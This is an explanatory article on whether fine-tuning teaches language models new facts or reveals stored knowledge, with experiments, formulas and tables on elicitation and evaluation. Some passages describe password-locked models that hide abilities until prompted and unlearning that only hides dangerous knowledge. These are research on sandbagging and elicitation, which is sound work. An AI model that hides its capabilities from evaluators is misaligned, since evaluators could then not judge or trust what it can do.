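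### Facts that training never mentioned

When nothing in the fine-tuning data bears on the test facts, any extra correct answers must have come from the model's weights or from guessing. The change in accuracy on such held-out facts has three parts:

change in accuracy = facts revealed + lucky guesses gained − facts damaged

Once researchers have ruled out better guessing, a net gain is a minimum estimate of how much knowledge training revealed. Training may have revealed knowledge even when there is a net loss, if the damage it did outweighed the gains.

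For example, Gekhman and colleagues found that a copy of PaLM 2 trained only on MaybeKnown questions did better on held-out questions than one trained only on HighlyKnown questions. The table shows where it gained, measured by accuracy at early stopping.

| Test questions | Trained on HighlyKnown | Trained on MaybeKnown |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 60.1% | 69.9% |
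| WeaklyKnown | 9.0% | 12.1% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The 9.8-point gain on MaybeKnown questions is about 240 more correct answers, if the test set has the same mix of categories as the whole dataset. If training on MaybeKnown questions had mainly taught the model to guess better, accuracy on Unknown questions should also have risen noticeably, but it rose by only 0.4 points. So training on some half-known facts made the model better at producing others.

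Gekhman and colleagues did not test why. One plausible reason is that training on HighlyKnown questions has little to correct except the format, whereas training on MaybeKnown questions strengthens the steps that lead from a subject to a stored answer, and other facts may depend on the same steps. A model doesn't need to train only on MaybeKnown questions. The copy trained on the dataset's natural mixture, about a quarter of which was MaybeKnown, scored 67.6% on MaybeKnown test questions.

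### Rewarding a model for its own correct answers

Supervised fine-tuning always supplies the answer, so it can teach and reveal at the same time. Reinforcement learning can leave the answer out. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes K answers to a question, each answer gets a reward r, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage of answer k = r_k − (average reward of the K answers)

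If one of the model's eight answers is right and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.875 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model is never shown the correct answer, so it can only be rewarded for a fact it has already produced.

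Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this limit by hiding secret codes in a training set and comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The main task was to read a field from a made-up personnel record in the prompt, but a few training questions asked for a code that appeared nowhere in the prompt, such as the two-digit code of a user called user80400. Both methods learned the main task perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none of it. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training set, at most 10 of the 1,536 answers the model tried during GRPO were right. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning of this kind is a poor way to teach arbitrary facts, at least in a model with half a billion weights that is rewarded only for exact matches.

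Reinforcement learning improves recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion weights, on trivia questions. The model reasoned before answering and had no documents to consult. They scored its final answer by exact match and, more loosely, by whether it contained the correct answer.

| Test set | Exact match, before → after | Looser measure, before → after |
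|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia, the source of the training questions) | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

On Natural Questions, exact matches tripled while the looser measure rose by only 4.2 points, so most of the gain in exact matches came from learning how to phrase answers. The looser measure is better evidence about recall. Ma and Hewitt also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the trivia questions, and the resulting model scored about 26% on TriviaQA, below the original model's 45.2% without reasoning.

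It was hard to identify what had improved in the model's reasoning. In many cases the trained model just reached the right answer sooner. When asked for Canada's first woman Prime Minister, the original model said that Canada had never had one, while the trained model named Kim Campbell.

A revised version of *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) points out that Ma and Hewitt did not separate better access to stored facts from exposure to the training data. This objection matters because question datasets often repeat the same facts in different words, as Lewis and colleagues found in Natural Questions. The revised paper describes an experiment that avoids this problem by training and testing on different kinds of fact. Reinforcement learning on rare facts enabled the model to produce common facts that it previously couldn't, as one would expect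 if training had revealed them.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used a program to find test questions that resembled a training question, then deleted those that a language model judged to be about the same fact. They also told the models being tested to answer without reasoning, so that deduction could not explain a gain. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions for three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

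| Training | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Supervised, on the dataset's answers | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

Reinforcement learning also helped on TriviaQA and PopQA, but not on SimpleQA, where the models almost never produced a correct answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the training questions much more than on the test questions, which suggests that it mostly taught individual answers.

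The same language model graded answers during training and in the test, so the trained models might have learned to give wrong answers that it would accept. Yang and colleagues compared its grades with those of human graders on 200 answers, and it accepted none that the humans rejected. Part of the gain may also come from learning which kind of answer a loosely worded search query calls for. That would still count as revealing knowledge, since the model must already have the answer to choose it, but it would be less impressive than recovering a fact the model could not previously recall.

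They also trained models on separate groups of questions, sorted by how often the original model got them right in 128 attempts. Training only on questions that it never got right produced 83% of the gain from the full training set, compared with 31% for questions that it got right at least 65 times. Easy questions help so little because the advantages are close to zero when nearly all the answers are right. The hard questions helped because the models occasionally got them right during training, which then made those right answers more likely.

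Gekhman and colleagues found the opposite with supervised fine-tuning, where the least familiar questions were the least useful. Supervised fine-tuning makes a model fit an answer whether or not the model already has some trace of that answer. In reinforcement learning, questions whose answers the model never produces have no effect, so the model learns only from questions whose answers it has some trace of.

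### Facts that come back after unlearning

Held-out facts can also test whether a model has lost information. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous or private material, a process called unlearning. If the model then fails questions about that material, it may still store the information but no longer give the answers. To check, researchers can retrain the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and test it on others. If it now answers questions about the others correctly, those facts must have been in the weights all along, because the retraining data didn't contain them.

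*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it. The researchers retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others. For facts learned in pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every unlearning method they tried, provided that the method had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Testing only the facts used for retraining would not have shown whether the model was recovering them or learning them again.

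The same ambiguity affects the training questions in any experiment. Testing a model on held-out facts can show that fine-tuning revealed something, but not whether it taught the model a training fact, such as that Benedict is in Hubbard County. Other methods are designed to measure how much information training could have added, or did add.

### How much a few weights can hold

If a fine-tuned model does much better after training has changed only a handful of its weights, the improvement must come mostly from the weights that stayed the same. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, applies this idea. The researchers chose a small number of weights at random, trained only those, and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they recovered:

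share recovered = (score with few weights trained − pretrained score) / (score after full fine-tuning − pretrained score)

Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to 50% of the benefit, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered follows an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained weights increases, across tasks, model sizes and model families. The researchers propose this relationship as a possible way to tell whether training revealed knowledge or taught it.

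To judge what these numbers mean for facts, we need to know how much a weight can store. Tan and colleagues measured this by training small adapters, the added weights that LoRA uses, to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens (word fragments) drawn evenly from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and a sequence carries 704. No rule can predict a random sequence, so if the trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference during training.

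The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight, compared with about 4 bits for full fine-tuning of the same small model. The table applies the adapter rate to unrelated facts with 100 equally likely answers each, so each fact takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

| Weights trained | Bits they can store | Facts they can store |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 to 34 | 3 to 5 |
| 100 | 200 to 340 | 30 to 51 |
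| 1,000 | 2,000 to 3,400 | 300 to 510 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 to 34,000 | 3,000 to 5,100 |

Suppose training 100 weights enabled a model to answer 1,000 such questions, all of which it had failed before. The answers contain 6,640 bits, and the trained weights could hold at most about 340 of them. Even if each weight used every bit of a standard 32-bit number, together they would hold only 3,200 bits, less than half of what the answers require, so most of the information must have been in the frozen weights.

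The argument is weaker when training changes more weights. Ten thousand weights could hold several thousand unrelated facts, so recovering 95% of the benefit by changing that many does not rule out that training taught the model new facts. The capacity figures are also rough. Tan and colleagues measured adapters on models with up to 1.5 billion weights, and the amount stored was still rising when they stopped training. Individual weights scattered through a much larger model may store more or less.

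The location of the trainable weights also matters. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of the same size on attention layers in a small model, and more than four times as much in a Qwen model with half a billion weights. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only attention layers, many millions of weights could change, but the model still learned almost none of the unfamiliar facts. A model's failure to learn facts therefore doesn't prove that the trainable weights had too little capacity, and an improvement from training a few weights is much more informative than no improvement.

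### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway and colleagues proposed a more direct measure, which they call excess description length. In their explanation, Alice and Bob start with identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions and answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob the first answer in code, using the model's predictions to make the message as short as possible. Both then train their copies on that answer, and Alice sends the next one. The length of each message in bits is the answer's surprise, the measure used earlier for single facts.

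Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss in bits on example i just before it trains on that example. The total length of Alice's messages for n examples is

first-pass codelength = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Alice and Bob may then train on the same examples for as many more epochs as they like, since Bob now has all the answers. Let L_test be the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Then

excess description length = first-pass codelength − n × L_test

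The first term is the number of bits that training supplied, and the second is the number that the final model would still need for n new examples. The difference estimates how much the model learned that applies beyond its training set. Researchers can calculate it from ordinary training records because it depends only on the losses from the first epoch and a test set.

Excess description length can be about zero even when training teaches a model many facts. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 100 equally likely answers. It knows the list of possible answers at the outset but not which answer belongs to which question, so each answer takes 6.64 bits to encode and the first-pass codelength is about 6,640 bits. The model trains until it has memorised all 1,000 facts. On new facts it is still choosing among 100 answers, so L_test is 6.64 bits at best and the second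 term is also about 6,640 bits, which leaves an excess of about zero.

The excess description length could even be negative. Earlier experiments showed that a model trained on unfamiliar facts often becomes overconfident. If it assigns 90% probability to some answer to every new question, and is right only one time in a hundred, its average loss is about 9.9 bits. The second term is then about 9,850 and the excess description length about −3,200. Donoway and colleagues proved that the measure is at least zero on average, provided training does not make predictions on new examples worse. Training long enough to memorise unfamiliar facts can break that condition.

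A model that already knows the facts but has never seen the answer format at first gives each correct answer a low probability, because it expects a different kind of reply. If its loss starts 4.5 bits above its final level and falls evenly to that level over 20 examples, the average excess loss is 2.25 bits per example. The total is 20 × 2.25 = 45 bits, and later examples don't add to it.

The measure is therefore 45 bits for training that taught no facts and about zero for training that taught a thousand. Donoway and colleagues designed it to measure what carries over to new examples, and they use random labels as a control that ought to give zero. Isolated facts help a model answer questions about other facts no more than random labels do, so a low value can't show that fine-tuning only revealed what the model already knew.

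The 45 bits are still useful evidence. They are far too few to contain the thousand answers the model can now give in the right form, so those answers must have come from the weights. Donoway and colleagues explain how so little information can have such a large effect. A question such as "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or another expression with the same value. A model that can produce all of these needs an example only to learn which one is wanted. Choosing among eight equally plausible ways of responding takes 3 bits, however much knowledge each one draws on.

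### Testing on the taught facts

Taught facts do register if the test asks about them. Donoway and colleagues describe a simplified model for this, based on a puzzle about collecting coupons. There are K facts, and each example, in training and in the test, picks one of them at random. The model knows a fact after seeing it once, which saves Δ bits whenever the fact comes up again. After n examples,

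excess description length ≈ K Δ [1 − (1 + u) e^(−u)], with u = n / K

For 1,000 facts worth 6.64 bits each, this gives the following values, shown beside the 45 bits for learning a format.

| Training examples | Taught facts: total bits | Taught facts: bits per example | New format: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 1,760 | 1.8 | 0.045 |
| 2,000 | 3,950 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
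| 5,000 | 6,380 | 1.3 | 0.009 |
| 20,000 | 6,640 | 0.33 | 0.002 |

When a model is taught new facts, the bits per example rise until the training set has covered most of the facts and then fall, whereas when the model already knows the facts and only the format is new, they fall once it has learned the format. Donoway and colleagues propose using this difference to distinguish teaching from revealing, and they report that it holds for arithmetic and reasoning tasks in models with 1 to 14 billion weights. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, a task that had looked like teaching then looked like revealing, and the information it needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

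The signature is hard to apply to facts in practice because a real model seldom learns an isolated fact from one example. Suppose the model learns nothing during the first pass through 5,000 examples and then memorises all the facts in later epochs. Every example has a loss of 6.64 bits in the first pass, and the final loss is almost zero, so the formula gives about 33,000 bits, five times the information in the 1,000 facts. This is an extreme case, but it shows how much the result depends on the speed of learning. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the training procedure and advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison.

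They also link the measure to the number of trained weights. Small adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight in tasks that revealed an ability, and above 1 bit in tasks that taught one. At the lower rates, storing 45 bits of format would take 450 to 4,500 weights, although the capacity Tan and colleagues measured suggests that about 20 could hold them. So needing a few thousand weights isn't by itself a sign of teaching, because training may be using them inefficiently to switch on something the model already has.

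### What the model could already produce

Li and Liu judge training by what the pretrained model could already produce in a realistic number of tries. They call these behaviours the model's accessible support and distinguish four situations. The table pairs them with examples from the experiments on facts. The match is approximate because Li and Liu were mainly considering reasoning and coding.

| Situation | What the pretrained model does | Example |
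|---|---|---|
| Elicitation covered by demonstrations | Usually produces the behaviour | Who founded Science of Mind |
| Tail reweighting | Produces it rarely, but within the limit | Scott McGrew's occupation, which PaLM 2 got right in a few samples |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Has to get through several unlikely steps first | The tenth king of Nepal, if the model has to list the earlier kings |
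| Unsupported | Never produces it in practice | Where Benedict is located |

The first two count as revealing. The last needs new information from training data or a tool. Barrier-crossing is a borderline case, and Li and Liu count it as creating a capability if training has to change how the model searches for an answer.

Their account of tail reweighting shows how training can make a rare answer common without adding any information. If reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, the best it can do is to multiply the original probability p₀ of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward R. For two answers a and b, this gives

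ln [q(a) / q(b)] = ln [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

Here q is the probability after training and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model originally gives the right answer a probability of 1% and its most likely wrong answer 50%, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The right answer becomes more likely than the wrong one if 1/β is greater than ln 50 ≈ 3.9, so β must be below 0.26. If the right answer starts at one in a million, β must be below 0.076. A light enough penalty can make either of these right answers common, so a large jump in accuracy doesn't show that the model has learned anything new. In practice, training must also sample the rare answer at least once.

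Yang and colleagues tested this idea on held-out facts. They took questions that the original models got wrong when always choosing the most probable next word, and counted the correct answers in 128 random attempts. They then checked which of those questions the models got right after reinforcement learning.

| Correct answers in 128 attempts before training | Share answered correctly after training |
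|---|---|
| 0 | 6% to 13% |
| 9 to 16 | about 52% |
| 65 or more | about 84% |

The trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 to 32. At 256 attempts the gap had narrowed substantially, so the original models could already produce most of the answers that training brought out. This fits tail reweighting well.

The questions with no correct answers in 128 attempts are harder to classify. At that limit, their correct answers lie outside the accessible support, so Li and Liu's criterion would count the 6% to 13% as newly created. But the training data didn't contain those facts, so training can't have taught them. A few may be lucky guesses, and the rest were probably already in the weights, with too low a probability to appear in 128 attempts. When the held-out test and the attempt limit give different results for isolated facts, the held-out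 test is the better guide.

Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique measure, and say it depends on the pretrained model, the method of choosing words, the way of judging answers and the computing budget. If a model gives a fact in 0.5% of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 8% in 16 attempts, 57% in the 170 that SliCK uses and 99% in 1,000. Laboratories that use different numbers of attempts could therefore disagree about whether the same fine-tuning run taught the fact or revealed it.

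A larger limit is not always better, because it also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, as SliCK's rule for Known does. A model that knew nothing about the thousand facts with 100 equally likely answers would still give the right answer at least once for about 820 of them if it had 170 attempts at each. By this criterion, fine-tuning would have revealed those 820 facts, although it had taught them.

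One remedy is to compare how often the model gives the right answer with how often it would by guessing. For Benedict, researchers could ask the original PaLM 2 the same question thousands of times and count how often it names Hubbard County, then do the same for invented towns that sound equally American. If it names Hubbard County no more often for Benedict than for the invented towns, there is no sign that it connected the two, and fine-tuning probably taught it the connection. If it names Hubbard County several times as often for Benedict, it had some trace of the fact before fine-tuning.

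## What does the asymmetry imply about using fine-tuning to find out what a model can do?

Sampling a model thousands of times is practical when the answer is one or two words long, but much less so for a task such as fixing bugs in a large program, where each attempt takes a long time to produce and check. People who evaluate models therefore often fine-tune a model briefly on examples of a task, test it again, and treat the new score as a measure of the ability the original model already had.

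The gap in learning speed seems to support this practice. Gekhman and colleagues took it as evidence that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. Turning that finding into a method of measurement requires several steps:

1. A model quickly fits facts that its weights already hold, and slowly fits facts that they don't.
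2. A short fine-tuning run therefore ends before the model has fitted many facts that its weights did not hold.
3. So whatever a short run adds to the model's performance was already in its weights.
4. Whatever a short run fails to bring out was not in its weights.
5. The same is true of skills.

The experiments on learning speed support step 1 and, at low learning rates, step 2. An evaluator needs step 3 to conclude that a model has a capability and step 4 to conclude that it lacks one, and neither step follows from the first two alone.

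### Does a quick gain mean the knowledge was there?

How much of a quick gain was already in the weights depends on how many of the training facts the model held. Suppose that a short run fits 90% of the facts a model holds but can't yet produce, and 10% of the facts it lacks. Count only the training facts that it got wrong beforehand, and let h be the share of them that it holds. Then

share of the gain that training revealed = 0.9h / (0.9h + 0.1(1 − h))

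If the model already knew 50% of the facts, then 90% of the gain came from revealing that knowledge. If it knew 10%, revealing accounts for 50% of the gain, and if it knew 2%, only 16%. These numbers are made up, but the problem is general. When nearly all the facts are unfamiliar, as when an evaluator tests for something the model probably lacks, even slow learning of them can supply most of the gain.

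Familiarity also comes in degrees, so learning speed gives no sharp line between holding a fact and lacking it. A formula from Li and Liu makes this visible. They describe supervised fine-tuning as if it gave each possible answer an energy, which is lower the more strongly training favours that answer:

E = −β log₂ (p_demo / p₀)

Here p_demo is how often the training data give the answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gives it, and β is a positive constant. If the data always give the same answer, p_demo is 1 and the energy is β log₂ p₀. The energy falls smoothly as p₀ falls, from −3.3β for an answer the model gives 10% of the time to −6.6β at 1% and −19.9β at one in a million. Li and Liu place the boundary between revealing and conferring at p₀ = 0, where the formula is undefined. Since p₀ is almost never exactly zero, they have to set a limit on the number of attempts. Stopping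 a fine-tuning run after five epochs also sets a limit, and another laboratory could reasonably stop after two or ten.

The number of epochs alone doesn't determine how strong the training was, because that also depends on the learning rate. A strong enough run fits every example, whether or not the model knew the answer beforehand.

A fine-tuning run can also be too short to reveal what a model already knows. When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2 only on WeaklyKnown questions, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions rose from 8.6% at early stopping to 17.2% after 50 epochs, though none of the test facts were in the training data. Accuracy on Unknown test questions rose only from 0.4% to 2.2%, so better guessing probably explains only a small part of the gain. The longer run revealed weakly held facts that the shorter one did not. However, it also lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions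 by more than 20 points.

No single stopping point will therefore reveal everything a model knows. Zucchet and colleagues found that mixing the old facts into the training data only partly prevents the model from losing them. A better approach is to test the model after every epoch and count a fact as known if the model answers correctly after several of them. If one correct answer were enough, each extra test would cause more lucky guesses to be counted as knowledge.

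### Does a failed run mean the knowledge was absent?

Fine-tuning can fail completely to bring out stored facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite the biographies they had memorised in a single fixed form, but no fine-tuning setting enabled them to answer questions about those people. Abilities in released models have also been missed at first. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that researchers have in numerous cases brought out latent abilities, sometimes long after a model's release. Earlier failures to bring out those abilities did not prove that the models lacked them.

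However, there is experimental evidence that fine-tuning is good at finding hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned the models again and tested them without the password. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a hidden ability in full. Training on one hidden ability also brought out others, including some locked with different passwords.

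If fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities this reliably, a failed run should count for something. Suppose it recovers an ability 90% of the time when the ability is there, and an evaluator thinks at the outset that the model is as likely to have it as not. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

A second, independent failure would lower it to 1%. But two runs on the same demonstrations are far from independent, so the evaluator should vary the examples, their format and the training method.

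The 90% is the weak point in this calculation. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for example when a model is better at the task than the people demonstrating it, because a model that copies a mediocre expert will look mediocre too. Greenblatt and Roger also used fine-tuning to create their locks, so more fine-tuning may undo them more easily than it would a failure that arose in pretraining, like the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. And because researchers have to know what they have hidden, this kind of test can only use abilities they already know how to bring out. It can't measure how often fine-tuning misses abilities that nobody has seen.

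Failed runs are therefore useful but limited evidence of what a model can't do. If several teams with expert demonstrations fail to get a model to do something, it probably can't do it under any method similar to theirs. One team's failure with 50 examples written in an afternoon is very weak evidence.

### Why skills are harder to judge than facts

Most evaluations test skills, so the argument from learning speed has to work for skills too. Training on a single example of a skill, unlike training on an isolated fact, can improve performance on every other case.

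Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can have a large effect. If a learner considers m rules equally likely, an example that fits only one of them removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. For instance, a model that can add, subtract, multiply and raise to powers might be given problems with an unfamiliar symbol, ⊕. The example 2 ⊕ 2 = 4 leaves three of the four operations possible. The example 4 ⊕ 3 = 12 fits only multiplication, so it supplies the 2 bits needed to choose among the four operations, and the model can now solve every problem that uses ⊕. A model that can't multiply could train on the same example and learn only that 4 ⊕ 3 = 12.

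Examples can give a learner only a limited amount of information about a rule. The paper also suggests that a yes-or-no label can carry more than one bit about the rule on average, which can't be right, because a label never gives more information on average than it takes to encode it. A single surprising label can give more than one bit. To choose among 1,024 rules with yes-or-no labels, a learner needs at least ten examples on average.

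*Bits That Count* reports measurements consistent with this. When training reveals an ability instead of teaching it, a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of the model's maximum performance. If one example takes a model from failure to near its best at a broad skill, the example very probably didn't teach that skill.

With a few hundred examples, the case is less clear. Two hundred sums with ten-digit answers contain about 6,600 bits, or 33 bits per answer. A short program for long addition takes perhaps a few hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, so an efficient enough learner could build the skill from those sums. Neural networks usually learn far less efficiently, but how much less depends on what else the model already knows. A model that can add 40-digit numbers of equal length may need very little training to handle numbers of different lengths, and it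 would be hard to say whether that training had taught it something new.

Held-out questions can't show whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it, because a newly learned rule works on them too. To find out, an evaluator needs a comparison model that certainly lacks the skill. If both models get the same training and the comparison model stays far behind, the model being tested must have started with something useful.

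### Thin wrappers over old abilities

Researchers can be sure of what a model has learned if they build it themselves. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues pretrained small Transformers on tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs in strings generated by an artificial grammar. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about a and 0.1% about b. They then fine-tuned the models to count b on strings that always had one more b than a.

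A model can answer these questions without counting any b's:

answer = g(f(x)), where f(x) is the number of a's in the string x and g(n) = n + 1

The fine-tuned models did well on strings that kept this pattern and badly on strings that broke it. For four a's and five b's, the rule correctly gives 5, but it also gives 5 for four a's and nine b's, which is wrong.

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that stays intact. When they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, they could remove the wrapper by deleting 5 to 15 neurons. The model could then count a's again and did worse at the fine-tuning task. A simple classifier could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's hidden states. The models learned to count b's properly when pretraining included more questions about b and the fine-tuning strings didn't all follow the pattern.

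This finding gives evaluators some support. Fine-tuning at the low learning rates common in practice mostly built on what the model could already do, so a quick gain is a sign that something in the weights is useful for the task. In this case, though, it was the ability to count a's, not b's. An evaluator who tested only on strings with the usual pattern would have wrongly concluded that the model could already count b's before fine-tuning. To catch this error, the test has to include cases where the shortcut and the real skill give different answers.

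Jain and colleagues also made the kind of comparison that skills require. They pretrained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The comparison model's pretraining data had contained no stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by another model. It includes only the removal method that left the models writing twists about as often as the comparison model before the final round of training.

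| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists in pretraining, removed at the higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists in pretraining, removed at the lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

All three models had the same score before retraining, although two of them had learned to write twists in pretraining. They differed in how fast they learned, but the difference was gone by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of 1/16, so each is probably based on about 16 stories, and most of the gaps are too small to rely on. The largest, 37 points between the lower-rate model and the comparison model after 300 steps, is harder to attribute to chance. The loss results also suggest a real difference, since the models that had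 seen twists reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps and the comparison models never did.

It would go too far to conclude from these results that fine-tuning hardly ever teaches anything, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis claims. Jain and colleagues define a wrapper as a change to an ability that is already relevant to the new task, and a model has no such ability for an unfamiliar fact. A small adjustment to what PaLM 2 knew about geography would not have produced the answer "Hubbard County". Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, and found that the higher rate could change the underlying computation. The best defence of their conclusion is that most real tasks resemble something in a huge pretraining corpus, so a large model will usually have a relevant ability to build on. That is plausible for skills such as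 summarising or translating, but much less so for a secret code or the address of a small company.

### What counts as trying when the weights change?

The counting model got right answers for the wrong reason, which raises the question of what it takes for a model to have an ability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt an old idea from philosophy, that people can do something if they would succeed when they tried. In their version, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing words, under which it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X.

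"Trying" is their shorthand for the part about explanation and doesn't imply will or effort. They propose testing for it by changing the input. The output should change when the edit matters for X and stay the same otherwise. If a prompt asks for the sum of 23 and 34 and the model replies 57, it may be adding. But if the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, replacing 23 with 24 will leave the answer at 57, so the model isn't adding. The counting model would also fail the test, because its answer doesn't change when more b's appear in the string. Harding and Sharadin give a similar case from real research, in which BERT, a Google model, scored well on deciding whether one statement follows from another largely by relying on shortcuts such as overlapping words.

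The definition splits a test score in two, provided that correct answers come only from genuine attempts:

score = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that succeed

A model could score 40% by attempting 60% of the questions and getting two-thirds of those right. If fine-tuning raises the share attempted to 90% and the model still gets two-thirds of its attempts right, the score rises to 60%. The model is no better at the task and only replies less often with clarifying questions, refusals or irrelevant text. A model that already attempts every question can go from 40% to 60% only by succeeding more often. Harding and Sharadin think that training from human ratings mostly changes how often a model attempts a task, so a model that rarely writes hate speech may still be able to. An evaluator can measure attempts and success separately by having graders mark whether each answer is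 an attempt, as well as whether it is right.

The account is harder to apply to fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture, so on their view fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success doesn't directly prove that the original had the ability. They accept that success as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest using the amount of computation to measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

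The rule that a model already had whatever a small amount of fine-tuning brings out fails for single facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 an invented fact with only 24 adjustments, a negligible amount of computation next to its pretraining, and the original model certainly didn't know that fact. The rule works better for broad skills, because a model is unlikely to gain one from so little training unless it already had most of what the skill requires. For facts, it is more useful to compare the training needed with how much the same model needs to learn something it can't have known.

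The idea that changing the weights produces a different model, while changing the prompt doesn't, is also partly a convention. Harding and Sharadin themselves say that whatever stays fixed across evaluations can count as the model. On this view, an evaluator who freezes the pretrained weights and adds a different small adapter for each task could treat the adapters as background conditions, like prompts. Whether the change supplied the answer would then matter more than where it was made.

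Harding and Sharadin already exclude prompts under which a model succeeds just by repeating what the user told it. The equivalent for fine-tuning is a training set that contains the answers to the test.

Their behavioural test can't detect such a training set, however, because facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining can both pass it. In either case, the answer changes with the name in the question and stays the same when the question is reworded. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o mini answered 98% of reworded news questions correctly, and it had learned the news from the training examples. Evaluators can use the definition to judge what a model can do now, but they have to look at the training data to find out where the ability came from.

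Harding and Sharadin's definition also differs from Li and Liu's on rare successes. It requires reliability, since a program that picked words at random could produce any correct answer once. PaLM 2 named Scott McGrew's occupation in only a few of its samples, so by their definition it lacked the ability under Gekhman and colleagues' ten prompts, though another prompt might have made it reliable. Li and Liu would say that the answer was within reach. If fine-tuning then made the answer reliable, it revealed something by Li and Liu's standard, but by Harding and Sharadin's it may have produced a model with an ability the original lacked. Both definitions fit the facts, so an evaluation should state which one it uses.

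Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a difficulty with models that never attempt a task. If training stopped a model from ever producing hate speech, whatever the prompt, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement that the attempt be practically available to the model, measured by the probability the model gives to outputs that would count as an attempt. This brings back the problem of degrees, because somebody has to decide how small a probability is too small.

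### A score that rises from 40% to 60%

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 500 factual questions and it answers 200 correctly. After three epochs of fine-tuning on 200 question-answer pairs, it answers 300 correctly. This rise of 20 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 3 points. With only 50 questions, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the evaluator should be much less confident in ruling out chance.

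**If the test facts overlap the training facts,** the overall score shows very little about what the model knew. The evaluator should separate the questions:

| Test questions | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About facts in the training data | 100 | 40 | 95 |
| About other facts | 400 | 160 | 205 |
| All | 500 | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |

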